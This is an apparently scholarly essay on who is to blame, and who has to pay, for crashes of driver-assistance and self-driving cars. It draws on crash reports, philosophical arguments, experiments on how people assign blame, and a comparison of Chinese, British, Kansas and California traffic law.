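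White's objection is good, but it does not apply equally to everyone in their nineties. Someone whose arms get tired on a long drive but who sees and thinks clearly could be an excellent supervisor. If she buys the car because her reactions have slowed or her memory is failing, however, she is relying on it to make up for a decline in the abilities she would need to correct it. She might still be safer than if she drove by herself, though Osmonbekov's article does not settle that comparison. Any improvement would come from the software, and her supervision would add very little.

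Rohullah Hashimi, the Uber driver who estimated that he relies on the system about 95 percent of the time, told reporters that his driving score in Uber's app had risen from 70 to 98 percent. TechSpot reports that Uber tracks things like braking and acceleration. The higher score is some evidence that the car drives smoothly, but Hashimi could get the same score whether he was watching every junction or daydreaming. His 95 percent estimate also measures only how often he uses the software, not how well he supervises it.

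### The Texas crash and the power to override

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 in Full Self-Driving mode was travelling along a residential street in Katy, Texas. The street ended at a junction where the car had to turn right, but it went straight on, left the road and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside.

ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026) reports on a crash that at first looked like a software failure in which the supervising driver didn't step in. The driver said the car was in self-driving mode. Police arrested him for manslaughter on 1 July, and he had not entered a plea when the article appeared in mid-July.

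According to federal investigators' preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), data from the car indicated that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was going more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone when it crashed. The Next Web reported that the NTSB had blamed the driver and cleared the software, but the agency had not yet determined a probable cause.

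The crash shows that the driver of this car could overrule its software with the accelerator. Even with the software on, the driver could accelerate to more than twice the speed limit towards the end of a street. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's imaginary car would have ignored John's foot on the pedal, but Tesla designed its car to respond. This supports the continuity view, because someone who can overrule the software at any moment has kept an important part of a driver's authority.

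But even here, the driver may have had final authority over the car without controlling it. He told police that he had passed out while using the system. Investigators also found searches on his phone complaining that Full Self-Driving was too timid, which may suggest that he pressed the pedal on purpose. If he did, he was controlling the car in the most ordinary sense. If he was unconscious, the car still responded to his foot, but he was not directing his foot and so had no control over the car.

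The power to override the car also does little for a supervisor who doesn't know she needs to use it. In 2025, the vehicle safety regulator opened an investigation after six reports of Teslas running red lights with Full Self-Driving engaged and hitting other cars. The people in the driver's seats had the same kind of authority as the man in Texas. Osmonbekov reports that the regulator is looking into whether they had any warning or enough time to respond.

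## Whether responsibility has to follow control

Both main views usually assume that whoever controls a car is responsible for what it does. Defenders of the continuity view argue that the user is responsible because she can override the software. Supporters of the replacement view argue that she often can't do so in time, so someone else must be responsible. If this assumption is wrong, measuring how quickly people take over does much less to settle who is responsible than either side hopes.

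### What the control principle says

The assumption that responsibility has to follow control comes from a widely held moral principle that people deserve blame only for what they could control. Suppose a driver with no history of illness has a seizure at the wheel and hits a cyclist. Nobody would blame her, because she could not have prevented the crash.

The principle has to cover what people do before a crash as well as during it, or it would excuse drunk drivers. In a better version, someone deserves blame for a harm only if, at some point, they could have prevented it by doing something we could reasonably expect of them, and could have known why they should. The tracing condition of meaningful human control relies on the same idea.

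Even this version of the principle is too weak to support either view, because it makes control necessary for blame but not sufficient. A careful driver in full control of an old car has done nothing wrong if she hits a child who runs out from behind a van. The principle also doesn't determine who should pay for the child's treatment.

### Relying on a machine, owning a dog and employing a driver

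We often hold people responsible for things they did not control, and some of these cases look a lot like self-driving.

One person who might be responsible is whoever chose to rely on the machine. Wang, who set his car to drive and went to sleep, deserves blame for that choice. But an owner who uses a Level 3 system where its maker allows it, and reads only when the maker says she may, has chosen reasonably. If the car then hits someone without warning her, her choice is part of the cause, but it is hard to see what we would blame her for.

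The owner of an animal can also be responsible for something she doesn't control. In many places the owner of a dog that bites a stranger has to pay, even if the dog had always been gentle and she had kept it behind a good fence. She deserves blame only if she was careless, for instance by ignoring earlier bites. *The Double Standard of Ownership* describes experiments in which participants never assigned more blame to property than to its owner. This may not hold for self-driving cars, since other researchers have found that people often blame them more than they blame humans for similar accidents.

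An employer who has to pay for a delivery driver's crash likewise deserves blame only for her own failings, such as setting a schedule that nobody could keep without speeding.

| | Blame | Duty to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Person relying on a machine | Only if relying on it was careless or reckless | Possibly, even if relying on it was reasonable |
| Owner of a dog | Only for carelessness | Often, even without carelessness |
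| Employer of a driver | Only for the employer's own failings | Commonly, if the driver was at fault at work |

All of these cases fit the control principle, because in each one blame goes only to someone who could have done better. But they show that not every kind of responsibility follows control. A defender of the continuity view therefore can't use the fact that dog owners have to pay to show that a car's user deserves a driver's blame. The user may still owe something even if she could not have stopped the car, contrary to what a supporter of the replacement view might argue.

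### Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin on crashes the user could not prevent

In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, the philosophers Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) asked whether it could be right to hold users responsible for such crashes. They assumed that fully autonomous cars would crash less often than cars with average drivers.

They first consider giving the user a duty to watch the road and intervene, which they accept as long as it reduces accidents and the user has a real chance to act. But they doubt she will have that chance once the cars are very good. Germany had about one accident involving injury for every 1.46 million kilometres driven from 2005 to 2009. If autonomous cars had one for every 2 million, a person who travels 15,000 kilometres a year would wait more than 130 years, on average, for the accident she was supposed to prevent. Very few people could stay alert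 that long. Some would also cause crashes by overriding a car that was driving safely.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin argue that if people typically can't intervene in time, blaming them for failing to is a form of defamation. They draw on the legal theorists Andrew Simester and Andreas von Hirsch, who point out that the state tells the public that someone did wrong when it convicts them of a crime, so it has a duty to get it right. If the state declares that a woman killed someone through inattention, when an attentive person could not have prevented the death either, it tells a damaging lie about her.

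This argument succeeds, but it excuses less than it may seem to. The state can still punish a Level 2 driver for reading her phone, because she did read it. But it can't truthfully say that her reading caused the death if the car ran the light so suddenly that an attentive driver would have failed to stop it too. The argument about alertness also applies mainly to very reliable cars, because someone who has to correct the system every week is regularly reminded to watch it and often has time to act.

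Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin then consider a user who has no duty to intervene but is responsible because she chose to use a car, knowing that it might hurt someone. In what they call Scenario B, the blame for a crash falls on whoever was using that car. They object that this person did what every other user did and was merely unlucky.

Someone might reply that we already treat drivers this way. If two people speed past a school and a child runs out in front of only one of them, we blame that driver far more, although the difference was luck. The philosopher Thomas Nagel accepts that luck can matter in this way, but only if the driver was already at fault. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin answer that no driver is entirely without fault, since everyone who drives knowingly puts others at risk. If the slightest fault were enough for luck to count, even the most careful driver who hit a child would deserve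 great blame, a conclusion they think Nagel would reject.

Their answer works only if luck makes either no difference to blame or an enormous one. Nagel could reply that bad luck adds blame in proportion to the original fault, so it adds a lot for a speeding driver and almost none for a careful one. But this reply would not work for Scenario B, because a person who chose a car that is safer than an average driver is hardly at fault to begin with, so bad luck would add little blame.

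They prefer Scenario A, in which all users share the cost of the accidents. Users have done nothing blameworthy, but they take part in a practice that endangers others, so it is fair for them to share its costs. A tax or mandatory insurance could collect the money, perhaps partly according to miles travelled. The scheme would cover only cars that their owners had maintained, updated and not tampered with.

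Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin call this moral responsibility, but since it involves no blame, it amounts to a duty to pay, backed by a moral reason. Their argument for that duty is convincing. It explains how someone with no control over a crash could fairly owe something for it, and the payment compensates the victim without anyone having to find a culprit.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's argument is much less convincing on why users should be the ones to pay. The company that builds the cars also takes part in the risky practice, profits from it and has far more influence over how risky it is. For a driverless taxi, the company also decides which streets the cars use. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin want to limit manufacturers' liability because too much of it might stop them from developing cars that would save lives, though they would still hold a manufacturer liable if it knowingly sold a car with a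 major safety defect. This argument about incentives depends on how much liability companies can bear, and it doesn't show that users owe more than manufacturers do.

They also assume that all users impose a very similar risk. Suppose one maker's cars injure someone every 2 million kilometres and another's do so every 500,000. If everyone pays the same per kilometre, people who chose the safer car subsidise those who chose the more dangerous one. The levy could be higher for the second maker's cars, but then it would depend mostly on the quality of the software, and it would seem simpler to charge the company that wrote the software.

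### The moral crumple zone

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin worried about what the state might say about users. The press and the public can also blame the wrong person, and Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that automation makes this more likely. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the human nearest to a failed system absorbs the blame despite having had only limited control over what happened, which protects the system's reputation.

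Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away, but the control room had no direct gauge of the water level in the core. The operators relied on the level in a different tank, which stayed full, and shut off pumps that would have cooled the core. Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident mainly to human error. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that the coverage paid too little attention to the people who designed the control room and to the managers who had let filters keep clogging.

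Her second example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew did not understand what was happening. American news outlets focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this plane.

Elish thinks this is more than ordinary scapegoating, because the rules lead people to blame the human. Regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If it does that and the plane still crashes, the pilot is the only part left that can have malfunctioned. Similarly, a driver using a Level 2 assistance system is supposed to watch the road, so the system may miss a red light and still be working as its makers said it would.

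She also discusses the fatal Uber crash in Arizona. Uber's software did not recognise the pedestrian correctly, and the Volvo's own safety features, which would probably have stopped the car in time, were disabled while that software was driving. Yet the local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the safety driver were possible.

The human doesn't always get the blame. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish suggests two reasons for this. Apart from patients' reports of pain, the technician had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the public heard about the accidents. A passenger in a driverless taxi resembles the technician in the first respect.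 A Level 2 driver is closer to the Air France pilots, because she has enough information to look responsible but perhaps not enough time to use it.

People who supervise cars may compensate for a system's failures as well as take the blame for them. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) describes research on 26 safety drivers who had learned to steer, brake and take over early to make up for faulty software. Such workarounds can hide design flaws from manufacturers and regulators, so a system may seem more reliable than it is until a driver fails to compensate.

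Elish has identified a real danger, but we can't use her concept to determine when it has occurred. We can call a driver a moral crumple zone only after deciding that she is getting more blame than she deserves. Elish notes concerns that the Uber safety driver was looking at a phone or streaming media. If she was, she deserved some of the blame, and the injustice was that Uber got so little for its own decisions. People can also be too quick to blame the machine, as with the Texas crash, which at first looked like a software failure.

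### When the human and the car both make a mistake

Researchers have used invented crashes to test whether people favour the machine. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and six colleagues, 2020) described cars with a main driver and a backup driver who was supposed to correct the main driver's mistakes. Either could be a human or a machine. In each story the car killed a pedestrian, and participants rated each driver on a 100-point scale.

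In some versions, the main driver was on a safe course and the backup wrongly swerved into the pedestrian. Participants then mostly blamed the backup, and it made no reliable difference whether this was a human or a machine. In other versions, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the backup failed to step in. Both had made a mistake, and here participants blamed the human more. The gap varied a great deal:

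| Study | Participants | What they read | Extra points of blame for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short story | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short story | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | Short story with a choice between killing one person and killing five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Realistic news article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000 | Realistic news article | 2.6 |

(The first three studies combined ratings of blame with ratings of who caused the death.)

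A human's presence seems to reduce the blame people place on the machine. In the first study, a machine that was the main driver scored 57 with a human backup and 68 with a machine backup, although it behaved identically. Participants rated the humans and machines as equally competent, so a belief that machines are less capable doesn't explain the difference.

Awad and Levine concluded that juries might let manufacturers off too lightly, and that national safety rules might be needed to make up for it. The fifth study supports this much less strongly than the first two. It repeated the fourth study with a representative sample of Americans instead of people recruited from an online work platform, and the gap in blame between human and machine shrank from almost 11 points to under 3. The smaller gap may be real, but the more striking result is that Americans blamed both heavily, with scores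 between about 66 and 70. This fits the shared-control view better than the idea that people let the machine off.

The third study's result also depends on the analysis. An earlier version of the paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), found no significant difference between human and machine in those cases.

Other experiments have found the opposite. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that machine drivers received more blame than human drivers across the situations tested. Participants also blamed mistakes in simple situations more than mistakes in new or complex ones. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a paper on mock jurors, points out that the result depends on what people are comparing. Someone may judge a machine harshly when it was driving alone, but more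 leniently when there is also a human in the car to blame.

### When the driver had little chance

Awad and Levine's stories did not say whether the human could have acted in time. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues investigated this in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022). They recruited 250 licensed drivers online and later excluded 12 who failed attention checks. Participants read about Robyn, whose car had been driving itself successfully for a long time. When the car met a situation it could not handle, it asked Robyn to take over immediately. Robyn failed to do so, and the car crashed.

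Each participant read one of five versions, in which Robyn was either paying full attention, looking for a podcast, thinking about dinner, reading the news or daydreaming about a holiday. They rated Robyn's awareness and ability to take over, and then how responsible Robyn, the car and its manufacturer were.

Participants understood that a distracted driver is less aware of the road and so less able to avoid a crash. But they held Robyn no less responsible when distracted, and they did not shift any responsibility to the car or the manufacturer. The researchers estimated that participants rated the car's responsibility about 65 points lower than Robyn's on a 100-point scale, and the manufacturer's about 56 points lower. It also made no difference whether Robyn had chosen to do something else or had drifted into thought.

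Beckers and colleagues call this a culpability gap, because people blame the driver more than her ability to prevent the crash justifies. They seem right about the daydreaming, which long supervision encourages and which people often don't notice. They are less clearly right about the news articles, because Robyn chose to read them, and we can blame a driver for getting into a state in which she can't respond, just as we blame a drunk driver.

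Many participants reasoned this way, writing that Robyn had chosen to use the car, should have known from the manual what it required and was supposed to be supervising. The few who mentioned human limits, such as slow reactions, held Robyn less responsible. The researchers had not told participants how badly people supervise automation, and 201 of the 250 had rarely or never driven a partially automated car. We don't know whether they would have judged Robyn differently if they had known more.

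People take control into account when they compare kinds of car. Zhai, Wang and Liu (2023), in *Human and machine drivers*, found that people held the human less responsible as automation increased, partly because they thought the human had less control. But people may be considering whether someone could take over in principle, rather than whether she could have done so in time. Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, found that people blame a human more when the car merely has a manual mode. ACSH's *The Illusion of Control* describes one of their surveys, in which 454 Americans read about a fully autonomous car that injured a child. Respondents saw the human as playing a larger part in the accident when the car had an override. An override that nobody could have reached in time may therefore make a car's user look guiltier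 without giving her any more control.

### Passengers and ambulance crews

Some people blame the user even when she has no control. *Not in Control, but Liable?* (Zhai, Wang and Liu, 2024) reports seven experiments with 2,668 participants that compared the owner of a driverless car, a passenger in a driverless taxi and a passenger in an ordinary taxi. None of them could control the vehicle, which caused the same harm to a pedestrian in each case. Participants held the people in the driverless vehicles more responsible than the passenger in the ordinary taxi.

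This was not because they thought those people had more control. Zhai and colleagues found the same pattern among Chinese and South Korean participants, whether or not the user was in the car. According to a later review, participants partly expected the users to foresee possible harm. That is a poor reason to treat the two taxi passengers differently, since a passenger in an ordinary taxi can also foresee that it might hit someone. A more likely explanation is that people blame the driver of an ordinary taxi and, when there is no driver, blame the nearest person instead, much as Elish would predict.

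That review appears in a survey by Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*. They asked 34 staff at a fire station in Himeji, Japan, to imagine ambulances that drove themselves and did not require the crew to touch the wheel or pedals. The staff then chose who would be most responsible for a crash:

| Most responsible | Ordinary driving | Emergency driving |
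|---|---|---|
| Crew on board | 21 (61.8%) | 19 (55.9%) |
| Driving system or its manufacturer | 8 (23.5%) | 9 (26.5%) |
| Fire department | 5 (14.7%) | 6 (17.6%) |

The staff trusted the ambulance less and felt more anxious about it in an emergency, but 30 of the 34 named the same party both times. Those who named the crew both times gave them about 85 percent of the responsibility, even though the crew might be in the back treating a patient on an emergency call.

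The survey is too small to show much about fire services in general, and its wording makes the result ambiguous. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi asked about "operational responsibility" without defining it, and did not say how the crash happened or whether the crew could have intervened. Some staff may have meant that the crew answers for whatever happens on its ambulance, as a captain does for a ship, and not that the crew would deserve blame. Still, most of the respondents, who might one day work in such a vehicle themselves, placed responsibility first on the crew.

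### What such judgements are evidence of

We could treat these results as evidence about who is really responsible. Blame is something people do to one another, and a theory that almost everyone rejects has probably missed something. Beckers and colleagues' participants also gave a serious argument: Robyn had accepted a job and then not done it.

But the judgements look too unstable to be strong evidence by themselves. The gap between human and machine shrank to a small fraction of its size when Awad and Levine's team asked a representative sample. Many people also blame things that most philosophers think can't deserve it. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* describes an experiment in the United States, Japan and Germany in which participants, on average, rated the moral responsibility of AI systems well above the middle of the scale. If we accepted public opinion as proof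 that the user is responsible, we would have to accept it as proof that the software is too.

The participants' reasons are better evidence than their ratings because we can check the reasons. The number of people who find an argument persuasive does not make it stronger. Whether Robyn's agreement to supervise is a good reason for blame depends on whether a person could reasonably be expected to do it. We have to judge that from the takeover research, which the participants had not seen.

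The ratings are better evidence of what people will accept. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, participants blamed a human-robot team about as much as a team of two humans, which also supports Danaher's prediction that people will look for someone to blame even when philosophers think nobody deserves blame. A law that blamed nobody might therefore leave many victims' families dissatisfied, even if it paid them promptly. But people seem able to separate blame from payment. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* cites a study in which participants held both users and developers responsible for harm caused by machines, but expected the developers to pay more.

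The blame people expect to face can also affect whether they use the technology. One of the Himeji staff wrote that, if drivers might have to answer for crashes that happen during automated driving, they would not use it.

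## How traffic law decides who the driver is

Most traffic codes require the driver to stop at red lights and keep to the speed limit, and the police fine drivers who don't. These rules could be applied to Packin and Baker because both were sitting at the wheel. If a driverless taxi with nobody aboard runs a red light, a police officer who sees it may have nobody to charge.

California had this problem until the summer of 2026. The Miami Herald wrote that driverless cars there had "gotten away with it", and a spokesperson for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said new rules would address the gap. Kansas had the opposite problem. Adell and Shelley explain in *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* that its laws used to require certain actions of a human driver, which implicitly banned any car without one.

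An early answer came in February 2016, when the American vehicle safety regulator told Google that it would treat the self-driving system as the driver of a planned car with no steering wheel or pedals. The letter concerned federal standards for how manufacturers build cars, many of which mention a driver. It did not cover traffic offences, which are mostly a matter for the states. Calling the software the driver did not satisfy all the federal standards either, because one required a brake that the driver operates by foot, which software cannot do.

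The idea has a more basic flaw for traffic offences, because a court can't usefully fine software or send it on a driving course. Lawmakers have since looked for a person or company to hold responsible for what the software does, and their choices have varied.

### China's draft law

On 25 August 2026 China's legislature gave a first reading to a revised Road Traffic Safety Law with a new chapter on automated vehicles. The public could comment until 26 September, according to MLex's *China seeks feedback on road-safety law revision covering autonomous vehicles* (2026). Chinese bills usually go through three readings, so the wording may still change.

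*Draft Revision*, an unofficial English translation, separates vehicles that perform the whole dynamic driving task in place of the driver from functions that help the driver with part of it. The ordinary rules apply to cars that have only driver assistance and to automated vehicles whose automated driving is switched off. If the woman with the phone was using a Level 2 system, she was the driver who ran the red light, just as Wang was still the driver while he slept in the passenger seat.

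If she was using automated driving, Article 97 would make the car's manufacturer or importer answer for the violation. The Chinese text, as Beijing News reports it, says the company must "accept handling" (接受处理), the usual phrase for a motorist who reports to the police to take a penalty. Xinhua's translation, "responsible for handling the violation", makes this sound more like paperwork. A company that thinks automated driving had nothing to do with the violation has to prove it. That seems fair, since the company is likely to understand the system's data far better than anyone else.

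Zheng Zhifeng, a law professor, explained the reasoning to China Youth Daily in terms that supporters of the replacement view would accept. He said that with driver assistance the user is still driving, but with automated driving the system is, so it is not really appropriate to hold the driver responsible when something goes wrong. His argument explains why the user should not be responsible, but not why the manufacturer should be responsible instead, when another firm may have written the software or may run the car as a taxi.

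The draft also covers less than some reports suggest. Yicai Global's *China Revises Its Road Traffic Safety Law to Include Self-Driving* (2026) says the carmaker is responsible for any accident while automated driving is on, but Article 97 is about breaches of traffic rules. In Sixth Tone's *China Moves to Address Self-Driving Cars in National Law* (2026), Zheng Fei, a legal scholar who advised the government on the chapter, says it does not fully deal with criminal liability and leaves open who is liable during a handover between the car and a person.

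The chapter doesn't state how much warning the woman must get before the system hands over control, or even that she has to respond to a warning. This is a serious omission. Suppose the system switches itself off one second before the car reaches the red light. On a literal reading, the car is then an ordinary car and the woman is its driver, although she would probably have no time to respond. An expert quoted by Yicai Global made a similar point about systems that disengage just before a crash. The public security ministry could fill this gap in the detailed rules it will write on handling violations.

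### Britain's user-in-charge

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a car travels "autonomously" only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings with a view to stepping in immediately. A Level 2 car fails this test by definition, so its user remains an ordinary driver.

The transport minister may authorise cars that pass the test and can drive safely and legally. Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", normally a company, which has general responsibility for keeping the car up to that standard. A public register lists the entity for each car, which avoids the uncertainty in the Chinese draft about whether the carmaker is the right firm to pursue.

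Some authorised systems will need a person available to take over. While such a system is on, that person is the "user-in-charge", someone in the car who is in a position to control it but is not doing so. The user-in-charge commits no offence for the way the car drives. If the car runs a red light, the company is responsible instead, and the minister can order the company to fix the problem, impose a financial penalty or suspend the car's authorisation.

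Officials must decide whether the car has broken a rule by imagining that a person was in control and asking whether that person would have committed an offence. They must also assume that nothing can be proved about the imaginary driver's state of mind. This works well for offences like Packin's speeding, which require no guilty intention, but would not work for an offence that depends on what the driver meant to do.

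The Act also provides for prison, but for deception rather than bad driving. People who give the minister false safety information, or withhold information they must provide, can get up to five years. The maximum rises to 14 years if accurate and complete information would have revealed a higher risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. A senior manager who consents to the deception is also guilty. These offences largely avoid De Jong's concern about blaming managers for crashes that nobody could have anticipated, because they punish people for concealing a danger.

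Under section 49 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, other laws still treat the user-in-charge as "the driver of, and driving, the vehicle". Her immunity does not extend to her own condition or qualifications, so she can commit an offence by being drunk or unlicensed. Climbing into the back seat does not end her role unless somebody else takes over or the system is switched off.

British law bans drivers from using hand-held phones, so on a literal reading the woman could be cleared of running the red light but still convicted for reading a message on her phone. Ministers can change how existing traffic laws apply to users-in-charge, and they will presumably need to do so if people are to do much else while the car drives itself.

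The Act calls a takeover request a "transition demand" and gives the user a set period in which to respond. During that period the car has to keep driving safely and legally. If she does nothing, it has to deal safely with that as well. Suppose the period is ten seconds, an invented figure:

| Time since the request | What happens | Is she liable as the driver? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | The car, still driving itself, runs a red light | No |
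| 9 s | She takes over, but the car is already going too fast to stop at the light | Only if she drove less well than a careful and competent driver would have |
| 12 s | She has not responded, and the car stops safely where stopping is illegal | She can be |
| 12 s | She has not responded, and the car drives on through a red light | Probably not, because the car failed to deal safely with her lack of response |

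The second row addresses the takeover research better than anything else in these laws, because taking the wheel does not make her responsible for a situation the car created a moment earlier. Under the last two rows, she is in more legal danger when the car handles her silence well than when it handles it badly, which is odd but seems right. If she ignored a clear request, it is fair to hold her responsible for the illegal stop that followed, while a car that drives through a red light after getting no reply was not fit to drive itself.

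To be protected, she also has to prove that she was the user-in-charge and, in most cases, that the period for taking over had not run out. The Chinese draft puts the burden of proof on the company. The British rule could be hard on a user whose only evidence is data that the company holds, although ministers may require companies to share it.

Some authorised systems will need no user-in-charge. For these, the minister can require a licensed operator to oversee the journey and to detect and respond to problems. If the operator's failure is the only cause of a traffic violation, the authorised company is not penalised for it. If two firms had been involved in the Austin school bus incident, the company behind the software could probably still have been penalised, because the remote agent's mistake was only part of the cause.

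None of this applies to any car yet, because the minister can't authorise a vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement of safety principles. The statement was still a draft when the industry association ITS UK published its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) in September. The government aims for full implementation in 2027, according to Carrilho of the website Net Zero Compare.

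### Kansas and California

Kansas, whose courts convicted Baker, passed a statute in 2022 that covers cars that can drive with nobody at the wheel. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Autonomous Vehicles; SB 313* (2022) explains that the state enforces its traffic rules "as if the vehicle has a licensed human driver on board". The registered owner counts as the operator while the automated driving system is engaged, and the police send the ticket to the owner by certified mail.

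The owner of a taxi fleet is likely to be a company, so the result is similar to Britain's. But suppose a woman sends her own driverless car to collect her son from school, and it runs a red light on the way. She gets the ticket, even if she was at her desk and a software update the night before caused the error. Two of the Kansas judges' reasons for holding Baker responsible might bear on her case. He had delegated the task voluntarily, as she did, but he was also apparently able to stop the car, and she was not.

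She is like a dog owner who has to pay for a bite she could not have prevented. The rule is a defensible way to make sure somebody deals with the ticket, but it is false as a statement about who did wrong.

The statute gives less guidance about a person at the wheel of a Level 3 car. She must have a licence, use the car as its manufacturer requires and resume driving when the system prompts her. The department's summary mentions no immunity like the British one, so a court might still be able to apply the reasoning in Baker's case to her. The statute would not have helped Baker, because cruise control does not perform the whole dynamic driving task.

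Under the California statute reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024), a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The state adopted the necessary regulations in April 2026, and police could begin issuing the notices on 1 July.

According to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), an officer may tell the car's remote operator that a notice of noncompliance is coming, then leave it in the car with the registration papers. The manufacturer must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer judged that the driving put people in danger. A manufacturer that fails to do so can lose its permit.

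The department's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), describes this as citing companies for moving violations. But unlike an ordinary ticket, the notice carries no fine under the statute. The manufacturer may contest what happened, and the notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe.

In another respect, a notice is much stronger than a ticket. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the department will investigate each notice and may restrict, suspend or revoke the permit of a manufacturer that can't fix the problem. A fine of a few hundred dollars would mean little to Waymo, but a suspended permit could affect every driverless car it runs in the state. The regulations also let the department limit the size of a company's fleet, the speed of its cars or the weather they operate in. These powers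 suit software better than a ticket does, since thousands of other cars may make the same mistake.

California has also kept a definition that fits the continuity view. The "operator" of an autonomous vehicle is the person in the driver's seat or, if nobody is sitting there, whoever causes the technology to engage. In a driverless taxi that might be the company, but it could also be a passenger who taps a button to start the ride. Sending the notice to the manufacturer means the police don't have to decide which. For this purpose the manufacturer of a converted car is whoever installed the driving technology, so the notice would presumably go to Waymo rather than Jaguar.

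The four laws agree about Level 2 and differ mainly in the last two columns:

| Who answers if the car runs a red light? | Level 2 | Automated driving, person at the wheel | Nobody at the wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| China (draft) | Driver | Manufacturer or importer | Manufacturer or importer |
| Britain (not yet in operation) | Driver | Authorised company | Authorised company, unless the operator's failure was the whole cause |
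| Kansas | Driver | Unclear | Registered owner |
| California | Driver | Manufacturer can receive a notice, though the person is still the "operator" | Manufacturer receives a notice |

### The duties that stay with the user

Even where a company answers for the driving, the person who uses or owns the car keeps some duties. A briefing on the British Act by a road safety charity, PACTS's *Welcoming the Automated Vehicles Act* (2024), describes them as non-driving responsibilities. The main ones are:

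- **Taking over when asked.** Kansas requires this expressly, and a British user-in-charge loses her immunity if she lets the time run out, provided the car copes safely. The Chinese chapter has no such rule so far.
- **Being fit and qualified to drive.** This applies wherever the person may have to take over. It would make little sense for a passenger in a driverless taxi.
- **Looking after the car.** In Britain the user-in-charge is responsible for its roadworthiness, including maintenance.
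- **Leaving the system alone.** The Chinese draft bans anyone from altering automated driving without permission. In Britain, a user who tampers with the car to make it drive itself where it isn't authorised to do so loses her immunity.
- **Parking and tolls.** A British user-in-charge who walks away from an illegally parked car is liable for where it stands, even if the software chose the spot. She is also liable if the car enters a toll road and nobody pays.

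A person can perform most of these duties before or after the trip, or with reasonable warning. Only at Level 2 does she have to notice within a second that the software has missed a red light. The duties therefore mostly fit the principle that people deserve blame only for what they could have prevented.

The duty to take over is the exception that could be unfair. It is fair if the warning is long enough and the car keeps driving properly in the meantime, as the British Act requires. A law that imposed the duty without those conditions would recreate the moral crumple zone that Elish described.

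### A South Korean proposal to ask about duties

At a seminar in South Korea's National Assembly on 10 August 2026, Kim Jong-gap, a non-executive director of the country's road traffic authority, proposed a different way to investigate. According to iNews24, he argued that investigators should establish who held which role, what authority and duties came with it, and whether they carried out those duties, instead of asking who drove. The people they would examine include the taxi operator, the manufacturer, the supplier of the driving system, the safety manager, remote staff and whoever maintains the car, as well as any driver.

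Kim also argued that criminal responsibility should depend on whether people met their duties, not just on the result. A mechanic who skipped a sensor check would then have failed in the same duty whether the car hit a cyclist or merely stopped in the wrong place. He wants one law to cover everything from permits to investigations and penalties, because South Korea's rules are spread across several statutes. His proposal is not a bill, though the chair of the Assembly's public administration and security committee also called for new standards that are not limited to the driver.

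This turns the shared-control view into a legal programme, and it would handle the Austin school bus case well. Investigators could ask whether the agent looked carefully at the picture, whether Waymo had trained its staff to recognise a school bus and whether engineers had dealt with a known fault, without having to call any of them the driver.

Kim's proposal would work less well for everyday enforcement. A police officer who sees a car run a red light can't investigate seven parties before writing a ticket. The proposal also depends on someone having written down the right duties in advance. If everyone did what their job required and the car still ran the light, Kim's questions would identify no offender, even though the car broke the rule. The British Act addresses this by letting the minister act against the authorised company for the violation itself and reserving most of its criminal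 offences for people who did something wrong. South Korea could reasonably do the same, holding one company responsible for each violation and investigating duties more fully after a serious crash.

### Whether a legal definition can settle who is responsible

All four laws follow the continuity view for Level 2. Above Level 2, the Chinese draft comes closest to the replacement view, because the manufacturer takes the user's place as soon as automated driving is on. California reaches a similar result in practice but keeps the older idea of an operator. Kansas applies the reasoning behind Baker's conviction even to owners who are nowhere near the car. The British Act is the closest to the shared-control view, because it makes the company responsible for the driving and the user responsible for her own fitness and for taking over.

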